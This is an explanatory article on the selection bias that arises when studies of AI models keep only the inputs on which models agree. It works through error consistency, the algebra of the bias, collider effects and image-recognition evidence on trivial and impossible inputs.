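# Selection bias from studying only the inputs on which AI models agree

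## What does it mean to study only the inputs where models agree?

Researchers who compare AI models sometimes keep only the inputs on which the models give the same answer. They do this when explaining one language model by means of another, comparing how models reason, or estimating accuracy without an answer key. This can distort the results, because the inputs on which models agree may differ from those on which they don't. Statisticians call this distortion selection bias.

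Suppose a researcher wants to know which words in a multiple-choice question lead a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) to its answer. The company that built the model sells access to its answers but keeps its internals private. A small open model runs on the researcher's own computer and costs almost nothing to query. So the researcher puts 1,000 questions to both models, finds that they choose the same option on 800, and uses the small model to work out which words mattered on those 800. The researcher then reports the result in a paper as a finding about the frontier model. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method along these lines.

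The *full set* is the 1,000 questions the researcher started with. The *agreed inputs* are the 800 on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong. The *retention share* is the fraction of the full set that is kept, here 80%. *Selection bias* is a quantity measured on the kept inputs minus the same quantity measured on the full set. Suppose the frontier model writes an average of 900 words of reasoning per question on the 800, and 1,100 on all 1,000. The selection bias in reasoning length is minus 200 words. Dropping 200 questions at random would have made the measurement somewhat less precise but would not have biased it.

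### Kinds of agreement

The simplest rule is to keep the inputs on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong. A stricter rule keeps only those on which they give the same *correct* answer, which also excludes every mistake they share. *DoubtLess* (2026), which presents a method for shortening a model's reasoning, applies the stricter rule in one of its comparisons. It reports the change in reasoning length over all problems, and again over only the problems that both the new method and ordinary decoding solved in every run. This is a related case, since it compares two settings of a model rather than two models, but the selection works the same way. Reporting both figures also shows readers how much the choice of problems matters.

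With more than two models, a researcher can keep only the inputs on which all of them agree. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, ran 13 image-recognition networks, which differed in architecture, optimiser and other training choices, on the 50,000 validation images of the ImageNet dataset. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. The networks may have given different wrong labels to the same image, so the share of images on which all 13 gave the same label is between 48.2% and 62.5%. Adding another model cannot raise that share.

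Models can also agree in how they represent an input. A network turns each input into a pattern of internal activity, its *representation*, and researchers can compare these patterns instead of the answers. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) describes earlier work by Hosseini and colleagues, who used such comparisons to split a fixed set of stimuli into a high-agreement and a low-agreement part. What counts as similar depends on which differences the researcher ignores. For example, two sets of activity patterns may look unrelated until someone rotates one of them. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point out that models with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations, and that representations that look similar can still lead to different outputs.

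Agreement between models is different from a model's agreement with itself. In a popular technique called self-consistency, a user asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, on the theory that an unsure model will give varied answers. But a model can repeat a mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and computed the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, that probability was 0.38 without reasoning and 0.51 with it. Reasoning raised the probability in all ten comparisons. Althoubi also cites a test by Ding in which shuffling the order of multiple-choice options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of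 the agreement had come from an option's position rather than its content.

Other models often don't repeat such a mistake. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) took five open models of similar size from different developers. For each question, they measured how similar a model's answers were to one another and subtracted how similar they were to the other models' answers. Among the 5% of cases in which a model was most consistent with itself, this gap was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. A model can therefore give nearly the same answer to a question every time while agreeing little with other models. Conversely, two models that both waver may match on the one answer the researcher happened to sample from each, so which questions enter the agreed set depends partly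 on luck.

### Why researchers require agreement

The case for requiring the models to agree is strongest when the aim is to explain a single prediction. If the small model answers B and the frontier model answers C, an analysis of the small model shows which words pushed it towards B, but doesn't explain why the frontier model chose C. Liu and colleagues give this reason and add that two models that disagree on an input probably also respond differently to small changes in it, which makes an explanation built from such changes less likely to carry over. Both points seem right, but they establish only which inputs an explanation from the small model may cover. They don't settle what the researcher can say about the frontier model in general.

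A different argument for studying only these inputs comes from experimental design. When two models give different answers, that alone could explain why they used the input differently. When their answers match, any remaining difference is in the process. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied this control to conventional prediction models on 24 datasets. In one example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the largest factor is prior convictions in one model (38% of the weight) and age in the other (42%). Across pairs of models with matching predictions, the two rankings of factors had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases.

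Such differences are possible because different procedures can produce the same answer. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that take different steps but always return the same list.

When the correct answers are unknown, researchers can use agreement between models as a substitute. This idea predates its use on chatbots. Two networks that each have an error rate of ε could in principle disagree on any fraction of inputs from 0 to 2ε. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that, for pairs trained the same way, the disagreement rate nearly equals ε. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that the two rates match on average if the predicted probabilities, pooled over many training runs, are neither overconfident nor underconfident. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends the approach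 to data unlike the training data and to pairs of networks with different architectures, where the conditions of the earlier theory no longer hold.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested how well a plain match between two language models' answers separates right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation, the match scored 0.756 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 0.898 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gap is plausible because two models that are both wrong will often pick the same one of four options, but seldom the same wrong number. Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness, except where models share a mistake. Gorbett and Jana also tested a finer signal, the probability that the second model assigns to the first model's answer. For one pair of models with nearly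 equal accuracy, it scored 0.42, worse than chance, which they attribute to the two models failing on the same inputs.

Sometimes researchers have to study a subset because the quantity of interest is undefined outside it. Althoubi's probability that two wrong answers coincide requires at least two wrong answers. On the 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model met that condition on 117 problems without reasoning and only 25 with it, so a direct comparison would have used different sets of problems. Althoubi repeated the analysis on the problems where both settings produced at least two errors, and the median effect changed reassuringly little, from 0.133 to 0.124. This is selection on shared failure, which is related to selection on agreement and has a similar drawback, since the fairer comparison describes only problems hard enough to produce at least two errors in both settings. Some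 tests of whether a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached an answer also require its answers with and without reasoning to match.

### How much agreement chance alone produces

A high retention share looks like evidence that two models work alike. Much of it can be a by-product of accuracy, since two models that are nearly always right have little room to differ. If model 1 has accuracy *p*₁, model 2 has accuracy *p*₂, and their errors fall on the inputs independently, then the share of inputs on which they are both right or both wrong is, on average,

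*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

If two models make errors independently, they are expected to be both right or both wrong on 50% of inputs when each is 50% accurate, and on 90.5% when each is 95% accurate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses the second figure to argue that raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues introduced *error consistency* to take the accuracy out. It compares the observed overlap, *c*_obs, with the overlap expected by chance, and divides the excess by the largest excess possible:

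κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

A κ of 0 means the models overlap no more than chance would produce, 1 means they fail on exactly the same inputs, and a negative value means they fail together less often than chance would produce. Suppose two models are each right on 900 of 1,000 questions. By chance, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for an expected overlap of 82%. If the observed overlap is also 82%, then κ = (0.82 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0, and the overlap is not evidence of a common method. The table compares this case with two others that have the same accuracies.

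| Of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 | 900 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| Overlap | 82% | 91% | 100% |
| κ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ for two models of equal accuracy as the share of responses that one model would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed overlap. The middle column shows what copying half the time would look like.

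Real models agree far more often than models with independent errors would. The 13 networks that Meding and colleagues trained were about 69% accurate, and all 13 were right on 48.2% of the images. If their errors had been independent and all images equally hard, all 13 would have been right on only about 0.8%.

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right, so it counts two models as overlapping even when they choose different wrong options. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a measure called CAPA, which treats different wrong answers as disagreement and can also use the probabilities the models assign to each option. On four-option questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would give the same answer about 81.3% of the time, slightly below the 82% above, because they would choose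 the same wrong option in only a third of the cases where both are wrong.

Unequal accuracy causes more trouble, and a frontier model and its cheap stand-in will usually be unequal. Klein and colleagues explain that a mismatch in accuracy limits how high κ can go. Suppose the frontier model is 95% accurate, the small model is 70% accurate, and the small model fails on every question that the frontier model gets wrong. Then κ is only about 0.22, even though the models' errors overlap as much as their accuracies allow. If exactly one model is perfect, κ is 0, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. The estimate is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval around a true value of 0.5 was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs.

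Researchers cannot test whether models agree more often than chance would predict after discarding the inputs on which the models disagree. On the remaining inputs, the models are always both right or both wrong, so κ equals 1, or is undefined if they made no errors.

A retention share alone, such as the 80% in the opening example, is not very informative. If the frontier model were 95% accurate and the small model 80% accurate, they would choose the same option on about 76% of four-option questions even if their errors were independent. Klabunde and colleagues warn that highly similar outputs may only reflect inputs that are easy to classify, and that unfamiliar inputs could bring out differences. The 200 discarded questions may be ordinary, or they may be the ones on which the frontier model does something the small model cannot. The researcher therefore needs to know which inputs the agreement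 requirement removes and whether losing them changes the conclusions.

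## How does keeping only agreed inputs change the sample?

Requiring agreement keeps a larger share of some kinds of questions than others. If two models agree on nearly all the easy questions but only a quarter of the hard ones, easy questions will be overrepresented among the agreed inputs, and the average of anything that varies with difficulty will be biased. A few lines of algebra give the size of the error. Statisticians and engineers worked out most of this for opinion surveys, medical samples and safety-critical software, but the same algebra applies to agreement between AI models.

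### The mix of difficulty levels

Sort the full set into levels of difficulty, where difficulty means how likely models of a stated kind are to get a question wrong. Let *w* be a level's share of the full set and *g* its agreement rate, the fraction of its questions on which the models agree. The requirement then keeps *w* × *g* of the full set from that level, and the sum of these amounts over all levels is the retention share. The level's share of the agreed inputs is therefore

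*w* × *g* / (retention share).

Keeping only agreed inputs increases the share of any type of input on which the models agree more often than they do overall, and reduces the share of any type on which they agree less often. For example, if the models agree on 80% of all questions but only 40% of the hard ones, the share of hard questions will be half as large among the agreed inputs as in the full set.

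The agreement rate depends on how accurate the models are at that level. Let *p*_A be the small model's accuracy and *p*_B the frontier model's. If their errors are independent within the level, the formula for chance overlap from the previous section applies, except that two wrong answers count as agreement only if they match. Let *c* be the chance that they do. Then

*g* = *p*_A × *p*_B + (1 − *p*_A)(1 − *p*_B) × *c*.

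*c* depends on the type of question. With two options it is 1, since there is only one way to be wrong. With four options it is 1/3 if errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, which is the baseline Goel and colleagues use. Real models tend to favour the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of four-option questions, they chose the same option about 60% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% on a legal benchmark.

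When *c* is high, agreed inputs can include hard ones. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and the two models are equally accurate. They agree on about 90% of questions where each is 95% accurate, and on 45% where each is 50% accurate. But they agree on 72% where each is only 5% accurate, because they usually choose the same wrong option. Requiring agreement then mostly removes questions of middling difficulty and keeps many of the trick questions.

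### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher gives 1,000 four-option questions to a small model and a frontier model. Their errors are independent within each difficulty level, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer a third of the time (*c* = 1/3). On the hard questions, the small model is 25% accurate and the frontier model 60%, so both are right on 15% and both are wrong on 30%. They give the same wrong answer on 10%, so they agree on 25% in total. The table gives the same calculation for each difficulty level, with counts averaged over many repetitions.

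| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the full set | 400 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Small model's accuracy | 95% | 60% | 25% | 63.5% |
| Frontier model's accuracy | 99% | 90% | 60% | 84.6% |
| Both right | 376 | 162 | 45 | 583 |
| Both wrong, same option | 0 | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Agreed inputs | 376 | 166 | 75 | 617 |
| Agreement rate | 94% | 55% | 25% | 62% |
| Share of agreed inputs | 61% | 27% | 12% | 100% |

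Hard questions make up 30% of the full set but only 12% of the agreed inputs. The frontier model's accuracy is 94.5% on the agreed inputs, compared with 84.6% on the full set.

Suppose the researcher wants to know how often the frontier model depends on multi-step reasoning, meaning that it could not have reached its answer without working through intermediate steps. Suppose also that it depends on such reasoning for 10% of easy questions, 50% of medium ones and 90% of hard ones, and that within each difficulty level this dependence is unrelated to whether the models agree. Over the full set, the frontier model depends on multi-step reasoning for 46% of questions, but a researcher who kept only the agreed inputs would report 30.5%.

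If the models share more of their mistakes, so that *c* is 0.8, the figures move closer to the truth:

| | Full set | Agreed inputs, *c* = 1/3 | Agreed inputs, *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 617 | 665 |
| Share that are hard | 30% | 12.2% | 17.6% |
| Frontier model's accuracy | 84.6% | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| Dependence on multi-step reasoning | 46% | 30.5% | 34.4% |

The sample has a more realistic mix of difficulty only because shared mistakes have let more hard questions in. Of the 117 hard questions that now qualify, 72 are ones on which both models chose the same wrong option, and analyzing those would mean studying why both models fail. The estimate of multi-step reasoning also still relies on the assumption that dependence and agreement are unrelated within a level, which is harder to believe for questions that both models got wrong in the same way.

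### Why both models look equally accurate

Models that agree on an input are either both right or both wrong, so their accuracies on the agreed inputs are always equal. In the example with *c* = 1/3, both are 94.5% accurate on those inputs, which is about 10 points higher than the frontier model's accuracy on all inputs and 31 points higher than the small model's.

Over the full set of 1,000 questions, the frontier model is 21.1 points more accurate than the small model. All of that gap comes from the 383 questions discarded because the models disagreed. Only the frontier model is right on about 263 of these, only the small model is right on about 52, and the two choose different wrong options on the other 68. The difference between 263 and 52 is 211 questions, or 21.1% of the full set.

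A researcher cannot use the agreed inputs to find out why the frontier model is better, because they include no question on which it did better. The researcher may still find that the two models reach the same answer in different ways, which could be a clue. But if the frontier model has an ability the small one lacks, keeping only agreed inputs discards every question where that ability changed the answer.

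Equal accuracy on the agreed inputs is also no evidence that the small model is a good stand-in, because filtering for agreement keeps only the inputs on which both models give the same answer, so their accuracies must match. The same is true of anything else computed from the answers alone, such as how often each model chooses option A.

### The bias in any average

The worked example used accuracy and multi-step reasoning, but the same method works for any property of an input or of a model's response to it, such as the length of the reasoning. Call the property *Y*, and let *G* be 1 when the models agree and 0 when they don't. The average of *Y* over the agreed inputs is the average of *Y* × *G* over the full set, divided by the retention share, which is P(*G* = 1). Subtracting the average of *Y* over the full set gives the selection bias:

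bias = E[*YG*] / P(*G* = 1) − E[*Y*]

= (E[*YG*] − E[*Y*] × P(*G* = 1)) / P(*G* = 1)

= Cov(*Y*, *G*) / P(*G* = 1).

E is the average over the full set. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if *Y* tends to be higher where the models agree and negative if lower. For multi-step reasoning in the example, E[*YG*] is 0.188 and E[*Y*] × P(*G* = 1) is 0.46 × 0.617 = 0.284. The covariance is therefore −0.096, and dividing it by 0.617 gives a bias of −0.155, or −15.5 percentage points.

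*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) derives this identity for a filter that keeps only the questions a single model answers correctly. The same algebra applies to agreement because it requires only a variable that marks which inputs are kept. It makes no assumptions about difficulty or about whether errors are independent.

The formula has an older relative in survey statistics. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954 and rewrites it as a product of three terms:

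bias = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

In this version, *f* is the retention share, σ is the standard deviation of *Y* over the full set, and ρ is the correlation between *Y* and staying in the sample. For multi-step reasoning in the example, the product is −0.396 × 0.787 × 0.498 = −0.155. The first term, ρ, matters most because drawing more questions from the same source doesn't shrink it. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for nonrandom samples, describes ρ as the only one of the three terms an analyst can control.

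In Meng's example from the 2016 US presidential election, people's willingness to say they would vote for Donald Trump had a correlation of only about −0.005 with being in the survey data. Meng calculates that even with a correlation that small, responses from 2.3 million people would be about as informative as a random sample of 400. The correlation in the worked example is about 80 times as large. By the same kind of calculation, the 617 agreed questions are about as informative about average dependence on multi-step reasoning as a random sample of 10 questions from the full set. A standard 95% confidence interval computed from the 617 would run from about 27% to 34%, well below the true 46%. Collecting ten times as many questions would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

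There is also a simpler way to write the bias:

bias = (share discarded) × (average over agreed inputs − average over discarded inputs).

In the example, the frontier model depends on multi-step reasoning for 30.5% of the agreed questions and 71% of the discarded ones. The difference of about −40.5 points, multiplied by the discarded share of 0.383, again gives −15.5. Because the difference can't exceed 100 points, a retention share of 80%, as in the opening example of the small open model and the frontier model, limits the bias in any percentage to 20 points in either direction, which is still a lot for many purposes.

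#### Bias between and within difficulty levels

The covariance splits into two parts. One comes from differences between difficulty levels, and the other from differences among questions at the same level:

Cov(*Y*, *G*) = Cov(E[*Y* | *D*], E[*G* | *D*]) + E[Cov(*Y*, *G* | *D*)],

where *D* is the difficulty level. The first part is large when levels with a high average of *Y* also have unusually high or low agreement rates. The second part is what would remain if every question were equally difficult by the researcher's measure. Dividing each part by the retention share gives its contribution to the bias. As Pan and Pan note, the split depends on the measure: a crude measure of difficulty leaves more of the covariance in the second part.

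In the example, all of the bias for multi-step reasoning comes from differences between difficulty levels, because the example assumes that dependence on multi-step reasoning is unrelated to agreement within a level. For the frontier model's accuracy, about 7.2 points of the 9.9-point bias come from differences between levels. The rest arises within levels because, even among medium questions, the models agree more often when the frontier model is right.

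Agreement doesn't always favour right answers in this way. Within a level, the small model matches a right answer from the frontier model with probability *p*_A, and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*_A) × *c*. A right answer is more likely to be matched only if *p*_A is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1/3, that threshold is 25%, which equals the small model's accuracy on the hard questions. It does no better than random guessing on those, so the 75 that are kept are a random quarter of the hard questions, and the frontier model's accuracy on them is the usual 60%. With *c* = 0.8, the threshold rises to 44%, and the frontier model's accuracy on the hard agreed questions falls to 38% because most of them are shared mistakes. Over all levels, this gives a bias of +5.2 points between levels and −2.1 within them. Some of the apparent improvement in accuracy when *c* went up therefore came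 from these two biases partly cancelling.

The bias is zero when the covariance is zero. This happens if the models agree on every input, if *Y* is the same for every input, or if *Y* is otherwise uncorrelated with agreement, which can occur by luck when the parts between and within levels cancel exactly. A small model that guesses at random on every four-option question would give an unbiased sample, because it would match the frontier model on a quarter of the questions regardless of their difficulty. So keeping few inputs doesn't necessarily bias the sample, and keeping 62% of them, as in the worked example, doesn't rule out a large bias. But an explanation of how the small model guesses would not help explain the frontier model.

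### Errors that are independent only within a level

The worked example assumed that the two models' errors are independent within each difficulty level, but they are not independent over the full set. The small model is wrong on 36.5% of questions and the frontier model on 15.4%, so if their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on about 56 questions. In the example, both are wrong on 102. Error consistency, the κ from the previous section, is about 0.23, even though one model's error doesn't make the other's more likely within a difficulty level.

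Software engineers came across this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program, since two teams working apart seemed unlikely to make the same mistake. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of that work, explains a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which each input has a difficulty θ, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Even if two programs fail independently on any given input, the probability that both fail on a random input is

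E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative. When one program fails on an unknown input, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In a small example from the review, a single program fails with probability 0.0058, so the joint failure rate would be about 0.00003 if failures were independent. The actual rate is 0.0037, over 100 times higher.

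A later model by Littlewood and Miller allows the two programs to come from different development processes, which is closer to the case of a small model and a frontier model. It replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two processes' difficulties. If inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied both models to programs written by 14 language models and concluded that correlated failure remains a problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI-written programs failed together on 429 test inputs, against about 115 expected under independence. Both results fit the pattern the models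 describe, but neither shows how much of the overlap comes from difficulty alone.

A positive κ doesn't show that two models work alike, since a mix of easy and hard questions can produce one by itself. The agreed set can also change while each model's accuracy at every difficulty level stays the same, if the models' errors are related within a level.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the algebra for the second point. They study false claims that both models accept as true, but their formula holds for any two error rates. If the rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and the correlation between the errors is *r*, then both models are wrong with probability

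*e*₁*e*₂ + *r* × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

The share of questions that both models get wrong can't exceed the smaller error rate or fall below *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 1. On the hard questions in the worked example, the error rates are 75% and 40%, so both models could be wrong on 15% to 40% of them. Independence gives 30%. With *c* still at 1/3, the agreed set could contain as few as 15 hard questions or as many as 115, instead of 75. If nothing changed at the other levels, hard questions would make up between 3% and 17.5% of the agreed inputs. To work out how many questions from each level an agreement requirement has kept, the researcher therefore needs the models' answers to individual questions, because accuracy figures for each level are not enough.

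### Two routes to agreement

Two models can agree because both worked out the answer or because both used the same shortcut. A shortcut is a rule that gets many test items right without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Agreement is then a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes. Selecting on a collider can make its causes look related when they are not.

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, illustrate collider bias with an example about a party. Some guests ate tainted sandwiches and some already had the flu, and both can cause a fever. Eating the sandwiches was unrelated to having the flu. But among guests with a fever, those who didn't eat the sandwiches must have had the flu, so eating the sandwiches and having the flu look negatively related. Selecting people into a study can create the same kind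 of bias. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for medical researchers, notes that if two variables both affect who enters a study, analysing only the participants amounts to selecting on a collider, which is a variable that both of them affect.

In an invented example with two AI models, a researcher has 400 questions of equal difficulty. Both models can work out half of them, and half contain a shortcut that both models can use. The two features are unrelated, so 100 questions have both, 100 have only the first, 100 have only the second and 100 have neither. The models agree on 95% of questions with both features, 90% of those with only one and 30% of those with neither.

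| | Full set | Agreed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can be worked out, has a shortcut | 100 | 95 |
| Can be worked out, no shortcut | 100 | 90 |
| Cannot be worked out, has a shortcut | 100 | 90 |
| Cannot be worked out, no shortcut | 100 | 30 |

In the full set, the models can work out 50% of the questions with a shortcut and 50% of those without one. Among the agreed inputs, they can work out 51% of the questions with a shortcut and 75% of those without one. The selection alone creates this gap, but the researcher might conclude from it that shortcuts tend to appear in questions the models cannot work out, or even that available shortcuts stop models from learning to reason.

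Nguyen and colleagues prove a rule for the direction of this bias when the two features are unrelated in the full set. The rule compares the agreement rate for questions with both features times the rate for questions with neither against the product of the rates for the two groups with only one feature. The false association is negative if the first product is smaller, positive if it is larger, and absent if they are equal. Here the first product is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 and the second is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the association is negative.

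The association can also be positive. On very hard questions, models might need both some reasoning and a helpful shortcut to reach the same answer. If they agreed on 90% of questions with both features, 35% with either one alone and 30% with neither, then reasoning and shortcuts would seem to go together among the agreed questions. The sign therefore depends on how the two causes combine. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (Gkatzionis and Seaman, 2023) extends this to several common kinds of regression. In their analysis, the bias is proportional to how far the combined effect on selection departs from the product of the separate effects.

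Selection can distort the relationships between variables as well as their averages. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) say that researchers working with large health studies often assume the relationships are unaffected, and argue that this assumption is unsafe. In research on AI models, these relationships are often the main interest. A study might ask whether a model writes less reasoning when a shortcut is present, or whether it gives shallower treatment to questions that resemble its training data. Filtering for agreement can change the answer even if every question is equally difficult.

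The two routes can also change averages within a difficulty level. Pan and Pan derive a formula for a case in which a model either relies on its written reasoning or does not. They apply it to correct answers, but it works equally well for agreement. If the model relies on its reasoning for a share *r* of the questions, and the agreement rate is *g*₁ when it does and *g*₀ when it doesn't, then

bias = *r*(1 − *r*)(*g*₁ − *g*₀) / (retention share at that level).

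In the worked example, the frontier model depends on multi-step reasoning for 90% of the hard questions, and the agreement rate there is 25%. Suppose the models agree only 20% of the time when the frontier model reasons in steps, because it reaches answers the small model can't, and 70% of the time when it takes a shortcut, because the small model usually takes it too. The overall agreement rate on hard questions is still 25%, but the share of hard agreed questions that depend on multi-step reasoning drops from 90% to 72%, and the estimate for all agreed inputs drops from 30.5% to 28.3%. If reasoning instead made agreement more likely, the agreed inputs would overstate how much the model reasons on hard questions. A researcher who knows only the retention share can't tell which has happened.

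### When the frontier model is always right

If the frontier model gets every question right, the two models agree exactly when the small model is also right. Whether a question is kept then depends only on the small model. In the formula for the agreement rate, *p*_B is 1, the term for shared mistakes is zero, and *g* equals *p*_A.

If the frontier model in the worked example were perfect, the agreed inputs would be the 635 questions that the small model gets right, and only 11.8% of them would be hard. If the frontier model still depended on multi-step reasoning at the same rates as before, the estimate would be 30.8% instead of 46%, almost as far off as when the frontier model made mistakes. But its accuracy would be 100% on both the agreed inputs and the full set, so a researcher who checked for selection bias by comparing the two accuracies would not detect it.

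Replacing one perfect frontier model with another would leave the agreed inputs the same, even if the two reasoned very differently. A better small model, however, would bring back some of the discarded questions. When the frontier model is perfect, *G* in the bias formula becomes an indicator of whether the small model is right, so the bias in any property of the frontier model's reasoning depends on how that property varies with the small model's success.

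Real frontier models still make some mistakes, but on a test they have nearly mastered, the agreed set will be close to this limit. In the worked example, both models got 583 of the 617 agreed questions right. On a nearly mastered test, almost all the missing questions would be ones that the frontier model can answer and the small model cannot.

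## Are the inputs on which models agree easier?

In the previous section's worked example, the agreed questions were easier because of the accuracies invented for it. Real models mostly show the same pattern, but they also tend to fail together on the hardest inputs. The most direct evidence comes from 2021 work on image recognition. The evidence for language models is indirect because most studies measure how accuracy, rather than agreement, changes with difficulty.

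### Trivial and impossible images

Meding and colleagues studied what makes one image-recognition network decide differently from another. Their 13 networks, described earlier, were the standard ResNet-18 and variants that usually differed from it in one respect, such as the starting weights or the order of the training images. Each variant had an error consistency (κ) of about 0.7 with the original. Switching to a different architecture made no more difference than allowing small random variations in the graphics hardware.

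These networks might simply have been too similar, so the team also compared 11 models that they chose for being very different. The group included a vision transformer, a recurrent network, a highly compressed network and OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. The results were close to those for the variants:

| Share of ImageNet validation images | 13 ResNet-18 variants | 11 very different models |
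|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 48.2% | 46.0% |
| In between | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Impossible | 14.3% | 11.5% |

For the 13 variants, an image is trivial if every network classified it correctly and impossible if every network got it wrong. For the 11 models, the main text allows one exception, so an image presumably counts as trivial if at least 10 got it right and impossible if at least 10 got it wrong. The abstract gives the same percentages without mentioning the exception. The safest reading is that 46.0% and 11.5% are upper limits on the shares of images that all 11 models got right and wrong, respectively. Only the remaining 42.5% of images could do much to distinguish one model from another.

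Meding and colleagues call this pattern *dichotomous data difficulty*, because most images are at one of two extremes of difficulty. They tried to reproduce it by simulating many easy images and progressively fewer hard ones, but the results looked very different. Mislabelled images explained only a little of the pattern.

The images that all 13 variants got right or all got wrong were easier on average than the rest. The variants' overall accuracy was about 69%, with 77% on these unanimous images and 56% on the others. But the unanimous images, which made up 62.5% of the total, included the 14.3% that every variant got wrong, so nearly a quarter of them were shared failures. Many of these failures would probably not count as agreement on a label, because ImageNet has 1,000 labels and the variants could choose different wrong ones.

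The team then removed the trivial and impossible images from the test set and recalculated κ without retraining the networks. For many pairs of networks, κ fell close to zero. Removing unanimous images lowers κ by itself, but only slightly with 13 networks. If each network were independently right on 90% of a set of equally difficult images, removing the unanimous ones would lower κ only from 0 to about −0.04. The networks' agreement was therefore concentrated in the trivial and impossible images. This doesn't explain why those images were easy or hard, because the networks' own answers determined which images counted as trivial or impossible.

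The networks' shared successes and failures reflect features that people can see in the images. In one experiment, nine observers each looked at 149 pairs of images. Each pair had one image that every network had classified correctly and one that every network had misclassified, and the observers had to pick the one that a network would be more likely to classify correctly. They were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 72% to 89%. In a second experiment, eight people described 300 images. The networks' average accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main category of object and 37% on those without one. It was 61% on images that showed objects in a normal way and 34% on those that showed them very oddly.

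Selecting on agreement also changes the mix of subjects. Keeping only the trivial images would over-represent birds, because about 60% of the bird images were trivial, compared with only 20% of the images of tools, containers and miscellaneous objects. Fewer than 5% of the bird images were impossible, compared with 10% of the object images.

Dropping the in-between images doesn't clean up the data much either. In a check using earlier human ratings, people disagreed about the label of roughly 9% of the in-between images, compared with 8.8% of the whole dataset.

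### Does difficulty belong to the input or to the model?

Evidence indicates that difficulty depends partly on the input and partly on the model. Inputs that are easy for one model therefore tend to be easier than average for another, but rating the inputs once would not fully predict which ones any two models would agree on.

*Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared many ways of scoring how hard an image is for a network. One score counts how often during training the network goes from classifying the image correctly to getting it wrong. Another is the network's average loss on the image, where loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. On the training images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, a single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation in the scores.

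One of the scores measured agreement by how closely the predicted probabilities of several networks matched. Its correlations with the other scores were the lowest in the comparison but still above 0.6. This is unusually direct evidence that models agree more on easier inputs, although it covers only images that networks had trained on.

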